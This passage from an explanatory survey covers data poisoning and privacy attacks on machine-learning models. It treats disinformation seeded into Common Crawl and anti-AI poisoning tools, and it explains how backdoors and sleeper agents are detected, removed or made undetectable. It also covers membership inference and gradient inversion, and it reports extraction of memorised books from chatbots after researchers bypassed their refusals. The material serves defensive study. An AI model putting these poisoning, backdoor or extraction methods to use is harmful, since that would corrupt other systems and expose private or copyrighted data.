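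Pravda articles have reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted 37 of them there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English a year later. They may not have reached any particular model, because developers filter the archive before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, removed the network's domains from its data. But not all developers filter by publisher. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) took all its state-media articles from FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl.

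DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from Pravda, because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Given the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word, which is strong evidence that it had trained on the text. But it could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The site could still have influenced the model, because a model can absorb a claim without memorising the article.

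DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. This is more plausible for subjects with little other text. The 40,000 pages are a small amount compared with ordinary reporting on the war in Ukraine as a whole, but they may include most of what exists about an invented scandal in a small town.

The evidence from live search is firmer, though researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33% of their answers. The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots the following month. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims, while 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them,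 and counting some answers as repeating the claims even though they had flagged them as false.

Nearly all the citations in the later study appeared in answers to very specific questions on which there was little reliable reporting. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many of these gaps. Whether the publisher planned to fill them makes little difference to a user who asks about one of those subjects.

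Other Russian material may spread more successfully. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports on a 2026 study by the British think tank Demos, which tested five models on 50 claims from an outlet under EU sanctions. In 16.6% of cases, the models used the material in a way that could spread it, for instance by repeating it uncritically. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

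### Poison Fountain and Nepenthes

Some people poison data to protest against AI companies. Poison Fountain, which Futurism covered in January 2026, asks website owners to feed crawlers corrupted text and code. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Participating sites forward each crawler's request to a central service, which generates a new document each time.

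For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 322 of these documents by hand and found invented facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68%. They then searched the Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own site. That is far fewer even than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor, and clean data can counteract general errors of this kind. The researchers did not train a model on the output. They also could not see what AI companies' own crawlers had collected, so the amount in private training sets is unknown.

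Of the tools Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied, only Nepenthes, an older one, was shown to have produced text that reached a released training dataset. It traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents from two of the crawls that went into FineWeb and found one page from the maze, which included a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". A single page of nonsense is unlikely to harm a model, but it had passed all of FineWeb's filters.

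### Nightshade

Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures slightly, so that an image generator trained on enough of them produces the wrong thing when a user asks for that subject. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for one prompt. People downloaded the software 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024.

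Download numbers are a poor guide to how many altered pictures are online or how many have ended up in a training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced only text and code. They cite later research in which this kind of protection weakened when developers adapted their training or enlarged the images before training. It is unknown whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial image generator.

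## Can poisoned data be found, or its effect removed?

Developers can catch crude poison, and the newest scanners find most simple backdoors in small and medium-sized language models. Poison that resembles ordinary data often goes undetected. A developer who identifies every poisoned example can remove the effect by retraining the model without them, but repairs that need less computation have proved unreliable in tests.

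### Hashes and signatures

Hashes, the file fingerprints that some image datasets now include, can reveal changes to any training set. Suppose the email provider hashes its labelled messages on the day its staff finish labelling them. If someone edits the file a month later, a new hash will not match the old one. An intruder who can edit the file might also replace the stored hash, so the provider should sign the hash with a key that it keeps elsewhere.

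The NSA guidance also recommends a signed, append-only database of the data's history. Staff can add entries but cannot alter old ones, so if someone crops a picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry and the original stays. If the provider later learns that one supplier sold it poisoned messages, it can use the database to find everything that came from that supplier.

Neither measure catches poison that was already in the data when the provider computed the first hash. Hashes stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, as long as the maintainer hashed the originals, but they don't catch a spammer's 400 invoices or a false Wikipedia edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the page. So a developer also has to examine the data itself.

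### Filters and attackers who adapt

Most developers discard text that looks like spam or abuse. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tested three such filters on sets of 500 to 1,000 poisoned conversations that taught a chatbot to steer users towards an attacker's target. Two rule-based filters rejected none of them. The third, a language model trained to spot unsafe replies, rejected 0.4% to 0.6%, presumably because politely steering a user doesn't look unsafe.

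Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so it can stop an attacker who pastes one paragraph onto thousands of pages. It would probably have missed the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, because they shared little apart from the trigger.

Outlier tests look for examples that differ from the rest of their class. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tried one on clean-label poison in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. Judging by the paper's figures, 2,000 of the 5,000 pictures in the class were poisoned. The filter discarded the 500 most unusual pictures in the class, of which 248 were poisoned. Discarding 500 at random would have removed about 200 poisoned pictures.

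Attackers can also design poison to pass these tests. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented three attacks that evade a wide range of common outlier detectors. For instance, a detector that measures how far each example lies from its nearest neighbours will accept poisoned examples that are placed close together.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018 that *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes, looks for outliers inside the trained network. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the network's internal representation r of each example, which is a long list of numbers. For all examples with the same label, the developer computes the average representation m and the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each example then gets the score

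(v · (r − m))²

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. The method works when the network has learned to represent the trigger strongly, because the poisoned examples then lie far out along v. It needs labels to group the examples, and most pretraining text has none.

A newer filter for fine-tuning data, *GradSentry* (2026), examines each example's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the model's weights. A few patterns dominate the gradients of clean examples, while those of poisoned examples are spread more evenly. The researchers attacked their own filter with full knowledge of how it worked, and it still caught every poisoned example in three question-answering datasets. In two of them, almost everything it removed was poisoned. In the third, judging by its scores, more than 40% of the removed examples were clean, although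 the model's accuracy did not suffer. The attack kept the usual trigger and target output, so an attacker who changed those might do better.

Results for pictures with captions are less encouraging. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), some filters caught 86–89% of the poison from two older attacks, while another caught 60–70%. The paper's own attack evaded filters better than the older attacks did.

Even removing 89% of poisoned documents gives limited protection. If a backdoor needs 250 documents, an attacker who expects to lose 89% of them has to plant about 2,300, which is still a tiny part of a modern training set.

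### Training many models and letting them vote

A developer can instead assume that some poisoned data will remain in the training set, and limit the damage it does. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into separate slices, trained one model on each, and used the models' most common answer.

Suppose the email provider trains 99 filters this way. It computes a number from each message and its label, divides it by 99 and uses the remainder to choose a slice. Because the choice depends only on the message and its label, adding or deleting a message changes only one slice. The provider also fixes the order of the examples and the random seeds, so an unchanged slice always produces the same filter. One added or deleted message can therefore change at most one vote.

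If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is certain to survive

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

changes, rounded down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, the provider first subtracts one vote from the difference.) Say that 80 filters call a message spam and 19 call it legitimate. Half the difference is 30.5, so the verdict survives any 30 additions or deletions. In the worst case, all 30 affected filters switch sides and the vote is 50 to 49. One more could reverse it.

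Rewriting a message counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one slice and the new version may enter another. The same verdict is therefore certain to survive only 15 rewritten messages. If the attacker can only change labels, the provider can assign slices by the text alone, and the verdict again survives 30 changed labels.

Unlike a filter, this method guarantees a result against every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. It reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. The last column below gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and guaranteed to stay so.

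| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

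With k models, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes, so a developer who wants more protection needs more models. But on the harder datasets, adding models made each one so inaccurate that the votes split and the protection shrank. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models, but this made the scheme more complicated.

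Training many models instead of one need not take more computing time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 small models on 1.28 million images took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long as with the single model.

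The method won't work for large language models because each model would get too little training data. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would give each one 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful chatbot. Voting also requires answers that can match, and while spam filters can all return the same label, chatbots will rarely write the same paragraph.

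### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can only examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studied this problem in a multi-year programme called TrojAI. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has comparable models for reference. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

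Neither carried over easily from images to text. Some clean models also had "natural Trojans", such as a learned association between cows and grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. The team, from Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and will often reproduce them. Their scanner works in four steps:

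1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It picks out strings that recur in those outputs, since the trigger is likely to be among them.
3. It places each candidate before a few test questions and scores three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
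4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave one fixed reply to a trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, but the last step for those models measured security flaws in code, so the testers had to know what kind of harm to look for. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring strings or did not make the final ten.

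The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only through an API can't scan it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that attackers could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use triggers that depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises treating the scanner as one defence among several.

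False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose that one in a thousand models in a public repository has a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. A test on 13 clean models cannot show that the false-alarm rate is as low as 1%, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

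The larger tests don't settle the question either. *EntropyScan* (2026), a scanner for models that handle both pictures and text, detected 97.3% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones. But the researchers trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored counterpart, whereas models in a repository come from many developers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows why that could matter. Its weight-based method detected every backdoor in the study but also flagged two of six clean models when the researchers included some trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an early version of another scanner raised false alarms over harmless text, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding files.

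Scanners can also fail completely on attacks their designers did not consider. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested scanners for models that locate objects in pictures, using backdoors that affect the whole scene. An earlier scanner was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The paper's new scanner averaged 96.3%, but it was designed with those attacks in mind.

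Some methods give an investigator leads instead of a definite answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could start from those phrases but would still have to find the trigger.

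### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient test, so better scanners will not solve the problem entirely. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

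One construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The firm adds a component that checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature, and reverses the decision if they do. On every other input, the model behaves exactly as before. To find an input that exposes the difference, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof assumes the bank can only query the model. Someone who reads the weights might notice the extra component.

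Another construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the procedure starts from. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, both of which are far simpler than large language models.

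Both results assume that the attacker trains the model, so they don't cover someone who only posts poisoned text on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data can probably be detected, because spectral methods find traces of them. Their proofs matter most to a buyer who distrusts the seller. If the seller supplies only computing power, the buyer can provide the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, though producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. Nobody has an equivalent remedy when the seller also designs the training.

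### Retraining, fine-tuning and unlearning

Retraining from scratch removes the poison's effect, but only if the new training data is clean. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison the developer missed will plant the trigger again in the new model. This is a serious problem when a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. Retraining a large language model is also extremely expensive.

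Further fine-tuning is cheaper, but its results have been mixed, as the experiments on whether poison survives showed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that training that disturbs a model's internal representations removed backdoors more effectively, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

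A repaired model may also stop misbehaving while still recognising the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures recognition and misbehaviour separately by training its test models to produce a fixed phrase whenever they recognise a trigger. If the phrase still appears after the harmful actions have stopped, the repair has left part of the backdoor in place. An ordinary backdoored model produces no such phrase, so its owner could easily mistake a partial repair for a full one.

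Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training computation. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

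No method removed every kind of poison. The best results were against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures in the training set, the image classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Continuing to train it on the clean pictures raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method typically failed against targeted poison, even though the model's general accuracy looked good. Another method reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but did not help GPT-2.

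Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples shift the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing the shift takes more steps. The shift also lies mostly in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. This agrees with Halder and colleagues' calculation that poison moves the weights furthest where clean data constrain them least.

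Later tests have not overturned these findings. *MUBox* (2025) again assumed that the owner had already identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept an image classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not when unlearning 5,000.

### Watching the model in use

A developer who cannot rule out a backdoor or afford to retrain the model can still watch for signs of one during operation. STRIP, an older method for classifiers, alters each input heavily and checks whether the answer changes. The answer usually changes for an ordinary picture, whereas a trigger tends to force the same answer every time. For language models, researchers have trained simple classifiers called probes on the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes separated triggered from normal behaviour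 almost perfectly in controlled sleeper-agent models, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

These monitors also depend on assumptions about the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the detector BEAT on six models whose backdoors changed a classification. BEAT was designed for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, and it failed because the classification backdoors did not produce the signs it relies on.

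Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor an agent's actions. A monitor can block an agent from downloading and running an unknown script whether the command came from a backdoor, a malicious web page or an ordinary mistake. Monitoring offers less protection against a model that gives false medical advice, because someone would have to know that the advice was wrong.

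## What can an attacker recover about the training data from a finished model?

An attacker can recover as little as a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a clinic's letter was in the training set, or as much as nearly the full text of a novel. In 2025, researchers got a commercial chatbot to reproduce 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book. That result is exceptional, as most of the books tested came out only in fragments or not at all. If a text appeared just once in a huge training set, it is hard to tell even whether it was included.

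### Why models leak

A model usually fits its training examples a little more closely than similar examples from elsewhere, and an attacker can look for this difference. It tends to be larger in models that overfit, meaning they do much worse on new data than on their training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data is strongly related to the success of a leading attack. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the risk without running the attack.

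A model can leak training data even when its average loss is only slightly lower on that data than on new text. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the difference was only about 10%. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) still recovered hundreds of training passages from it word for word. The model fitted a small number of examples far more closely than the rest, which the average didn't show.

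Researchers say a model has memorised a piece of training data when its weights contain enough information to reconstruct it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that a model may have to memorise some examples to perform as well as possible on new ones. For instance, if the email provider's training set contains only one legitimate message in Welsh, the filter has no other example to help it recognise the next one.

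### Membership inference

Of the attacks in this section, membership inference reveals the least, since the attacker must already have the record. Attacks that recover part or all of a record are stronger, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). But membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

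The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. It often fails because some records are easy for any model. A routine delivery notice gets a low loss from almost every spam filter, including those that never trained on it.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues dealt with this by estimating how a model would respond to each record with and without having trained on it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, would target the clinic's letter.

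1. The attacker collects similar mail and trains 256 filters on random selections from it. Half of the selections include the letter. These imitations of the real filter are called shadow models.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, "legitimate", and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out the values close to 100%, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
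3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the letter and another to those that didn't. Say the first has an average of 5 (a probability of 99.3%) and the second an average of 2 (88%), and both have a standard deviation of 1.
4. The attacker submits the letter to the provider's real filter, which gives "legitimate" a probability of 99.5%. This converts to φ = 5.29.
5. The attacker divides the height of the first curve at 5.29 by the height of the second:

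exp(−(5.29 − 5)² / 2) / exp(−(5.29 − 2)² / 2) ≈ 215

The filter's answer is about 215 times as likely if the letter was in the training set than if it was not. A filter that had not trained on the letter would give a score this high only about once in 2,000 cases. For the delivery notice, the two averages might be 5.4 and 5.3. The same answer of 99.5% would then give a ratio of about 1, and the attacker could not tell from it whether the notice was in the training set.

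The attacker needs a model that outputs confidence scores and enough computing power to train the shadow models. A version that needs less computing power uses only shadow models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most 20% fewer training-set members than the full attack.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

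The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Many earlier studies instead reported accuracy on an even mixture of members and non-members. That measure made the simple loss attack look more useful than it was. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. It was good at recognising non-members, which is rarely what an attacker wants.

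At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found essentially none of the members, while LiRA found 8.4%. LiRA found 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, and 1.4% on a small language model trained on the same Wikipedia text 20 times.

LiRA finds only 8.4% of members, but an attacker can be fairly sure that the records it flags were in the training set. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 letters, of which 1,000 were in the training set. An attack that correctly classifies 60% of members and 60% of non-members would flag 600 members and 3,600 non-members. LiRA would flag 84 members and 9 non-members.

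Unusual records, or outliers, tend to influence a model more than ordinary ones. One copy of a form letter hardly changes a filter trained on thousands like it, but the only letter about a rare disease might change it noticeably. People with the most unusual records may therefore have the most reason to worry about membership inference.

### Strong attacks on language models

Many studies used weaker attacks because training hundreds of shadow copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers. Some reported good results, but they often compared old text from the training set with text published after the model was trained. An attack could succeed in such a test just by recognising newer subjects. In fairer tests, the weaker attacks often did little better than guessing.

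Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacks or the models were responsible in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each test. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

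LiRA beat guessing, but not by much. When the models trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model of 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size under these conditions, although larger models leaked more when every size trained on the same amount of data.

Training on the same text repeatedly made the attack more successful. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Hayes and colleagues studied only pretraining, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model many times on the same few thousand patient records may be closer to the ten-pass case than to the one-pass case.

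The result for an individual text could also change from "member" to "non-member" when the same kind of model was trained again with a different random seed. One such test would therefore give a writer only weak evidence that a company trained on a particular article.

### Model inversion

Model inversion can reveal information the attacker doesn't already have. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. An attacker who knows a patient's age, weight and actual dose can enter each possible genetic variant into the model and see which one gives a dose closest to the real one, allowing for how common each variant is. This method predicted patients' genetic markers more accurately than population frequencies alone.

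The following year, Fredrikson and colleagues applied the idea to face recognition. They attacked a classifier that takes a picture and returns a confidence score for each name it was trained to recognise. The attacker picks a name and repeatedly adjusts an image to raise that name's score, which produces a blurred but often recognisable portrait.

The attack worked on faces because each category contained pictures of only one person, so a typical example of the category looked like that person. Inverting a spam filter would give only a list of typical spam words. The warfarin attack can expose the genes of a patient whose record was never in the training set, because genes affect the dose in everyone and a good dosing model captures that effect. A rule that protects only the people in the dataset would not help that patient.

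### Gradient inversion

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. For example, a central server might send the current weights to five hospitals. Each hospital uses its own records to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error, and sends it back. The server combines the gradients, updates the weights and starts again. The records never leave the hospitals, but anyone who sees the gradients, including whoever runs the server, could use them to reconstruct the records. This attack is called gradient inversion, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for a finished model.

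The spam filter shows why this is possible. It calculates a score s for each message:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i appears, wᵢ is that word's weight, and b is an adjustable constant that sets the threshold. If the filter turns s into a probability of spam and e is that probability minus the correct answer (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate), the usual training method gives these gradients for a single message:

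gradient for wᵢ = e · xᵢ

gradient for b = e

Dividing the first by the second gives xᵢ, so whoever runs the server can work out exactly how often each word appears in the message. The sign of e also reveals the label, because e is negative for spam and positive for legitimate mail.

Reconstructing an input from a more complicated network usually takes a search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed how to start with invented data and adjust it until it produces nearly the same gradient as the real data. The search tries to minimise

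‖gradient of the invented data − gradient received‖²

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) reconstructed training data by searching for inputs that would produce the same gradient. In its experiments, the search recovered images accurately to the pixel and text token by token. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) reported that this search had trouble settling on an answer and did not consistently find the right labels. It proved that, for a common type of classifier, the labels can be calculated directly from the gradient, and doing so allowed it to recover the data more accurately.

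Combining many records in one update makes the attacker's job harder, a protection that an update based on one or two records lacks. If the email provider averages the gradients of 100 messages, the simple division no longer separates one message from another.

### Extracting text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

An attacker can extract training data without already having a copy of the text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and looked for passages it might have memorised. One method compared the probability GPT-2 gave a passage with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. If a passage compressed poorly but GPT-2 gave it a high probability, the model had probably trained on it. The researchers selected 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 were in the training data.

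Most of the 604 passages were things like news headlines, error logs and licences, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. All the passages came from public web pages, although some of the material had since been taken offline. A model trained on private email could expose far more sensitive information.

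*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that extraction from GPT-2 had looked rare mainly because memorised text was hard to check for. Only 604 passages had been found, although the model had trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data and used a program to search that data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model.

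ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first seemed much safer, because only 0.02% of the tokens it generated belonged to a sequence that matched known web text. The researchers then found a type of prompt that disrupted its conversational style and raised this rate about 150-fold. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They examined 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could recover about a gigabyte of text.

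These figures are probably too low. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with nine terabytes of text from public datasets. When they searched the web by hand for a sample of 494 outputs, they found about twice as many matches as the dataset comparison had. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

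Experiments on ChatGPT also showed how easily a privacy test can miss memorised text. The researchers took passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and gave it everything except the last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of the passages correctly, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%. Turning the model into a chatbot had made the text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights, so a developer who tested only with ordinary requests would have found little sign of memorisation.

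### Recovering whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested how much of particular works a model can contain. They examined 14 models with downloadable weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

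p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one token, given all the tokens before it. The product is normally tiny. Even if every token had a 90% chance, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, and repeated the test at closely spaced points throughout each book. To check for false alarms, they also tested books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage in those books came close to 0.1%.

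The results varied widely from book to book. Of the first Harry Potter book, 91% lay in passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing, and 43% in passages it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing. The researchers used the model to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Only 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* met the 1% threshold. Results also differed between models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for one from Alibaba.

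Commercial chatbots have safety training and filters meant to stop this kind of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). The table shows what they recovered from the first Harry Potter book, counting only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words. The costs exclude the initial attempts to get around a model's refusals.

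| Model | Did the researchers have to bypass refusals? | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best single run, so the table doesn't rank the models' safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025.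 Three months later, their method still worked on some of the systems.

### What makes text likely to be memorised

Attackers can recover text much more easily when the training data repeats it many times. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found a page in GPT-2's training data that listed the same web links over and over. The largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times. A medium-sized version reproduced about half of the links, and the smallest reproduced none.

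Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured both effects on a larger scale in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using models from the GPT-Neo family with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They chose test passages that appeared from a few to hundreds of times in the training data. The share that a model could complete exactly rose steadily with the number of repetitions, and by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

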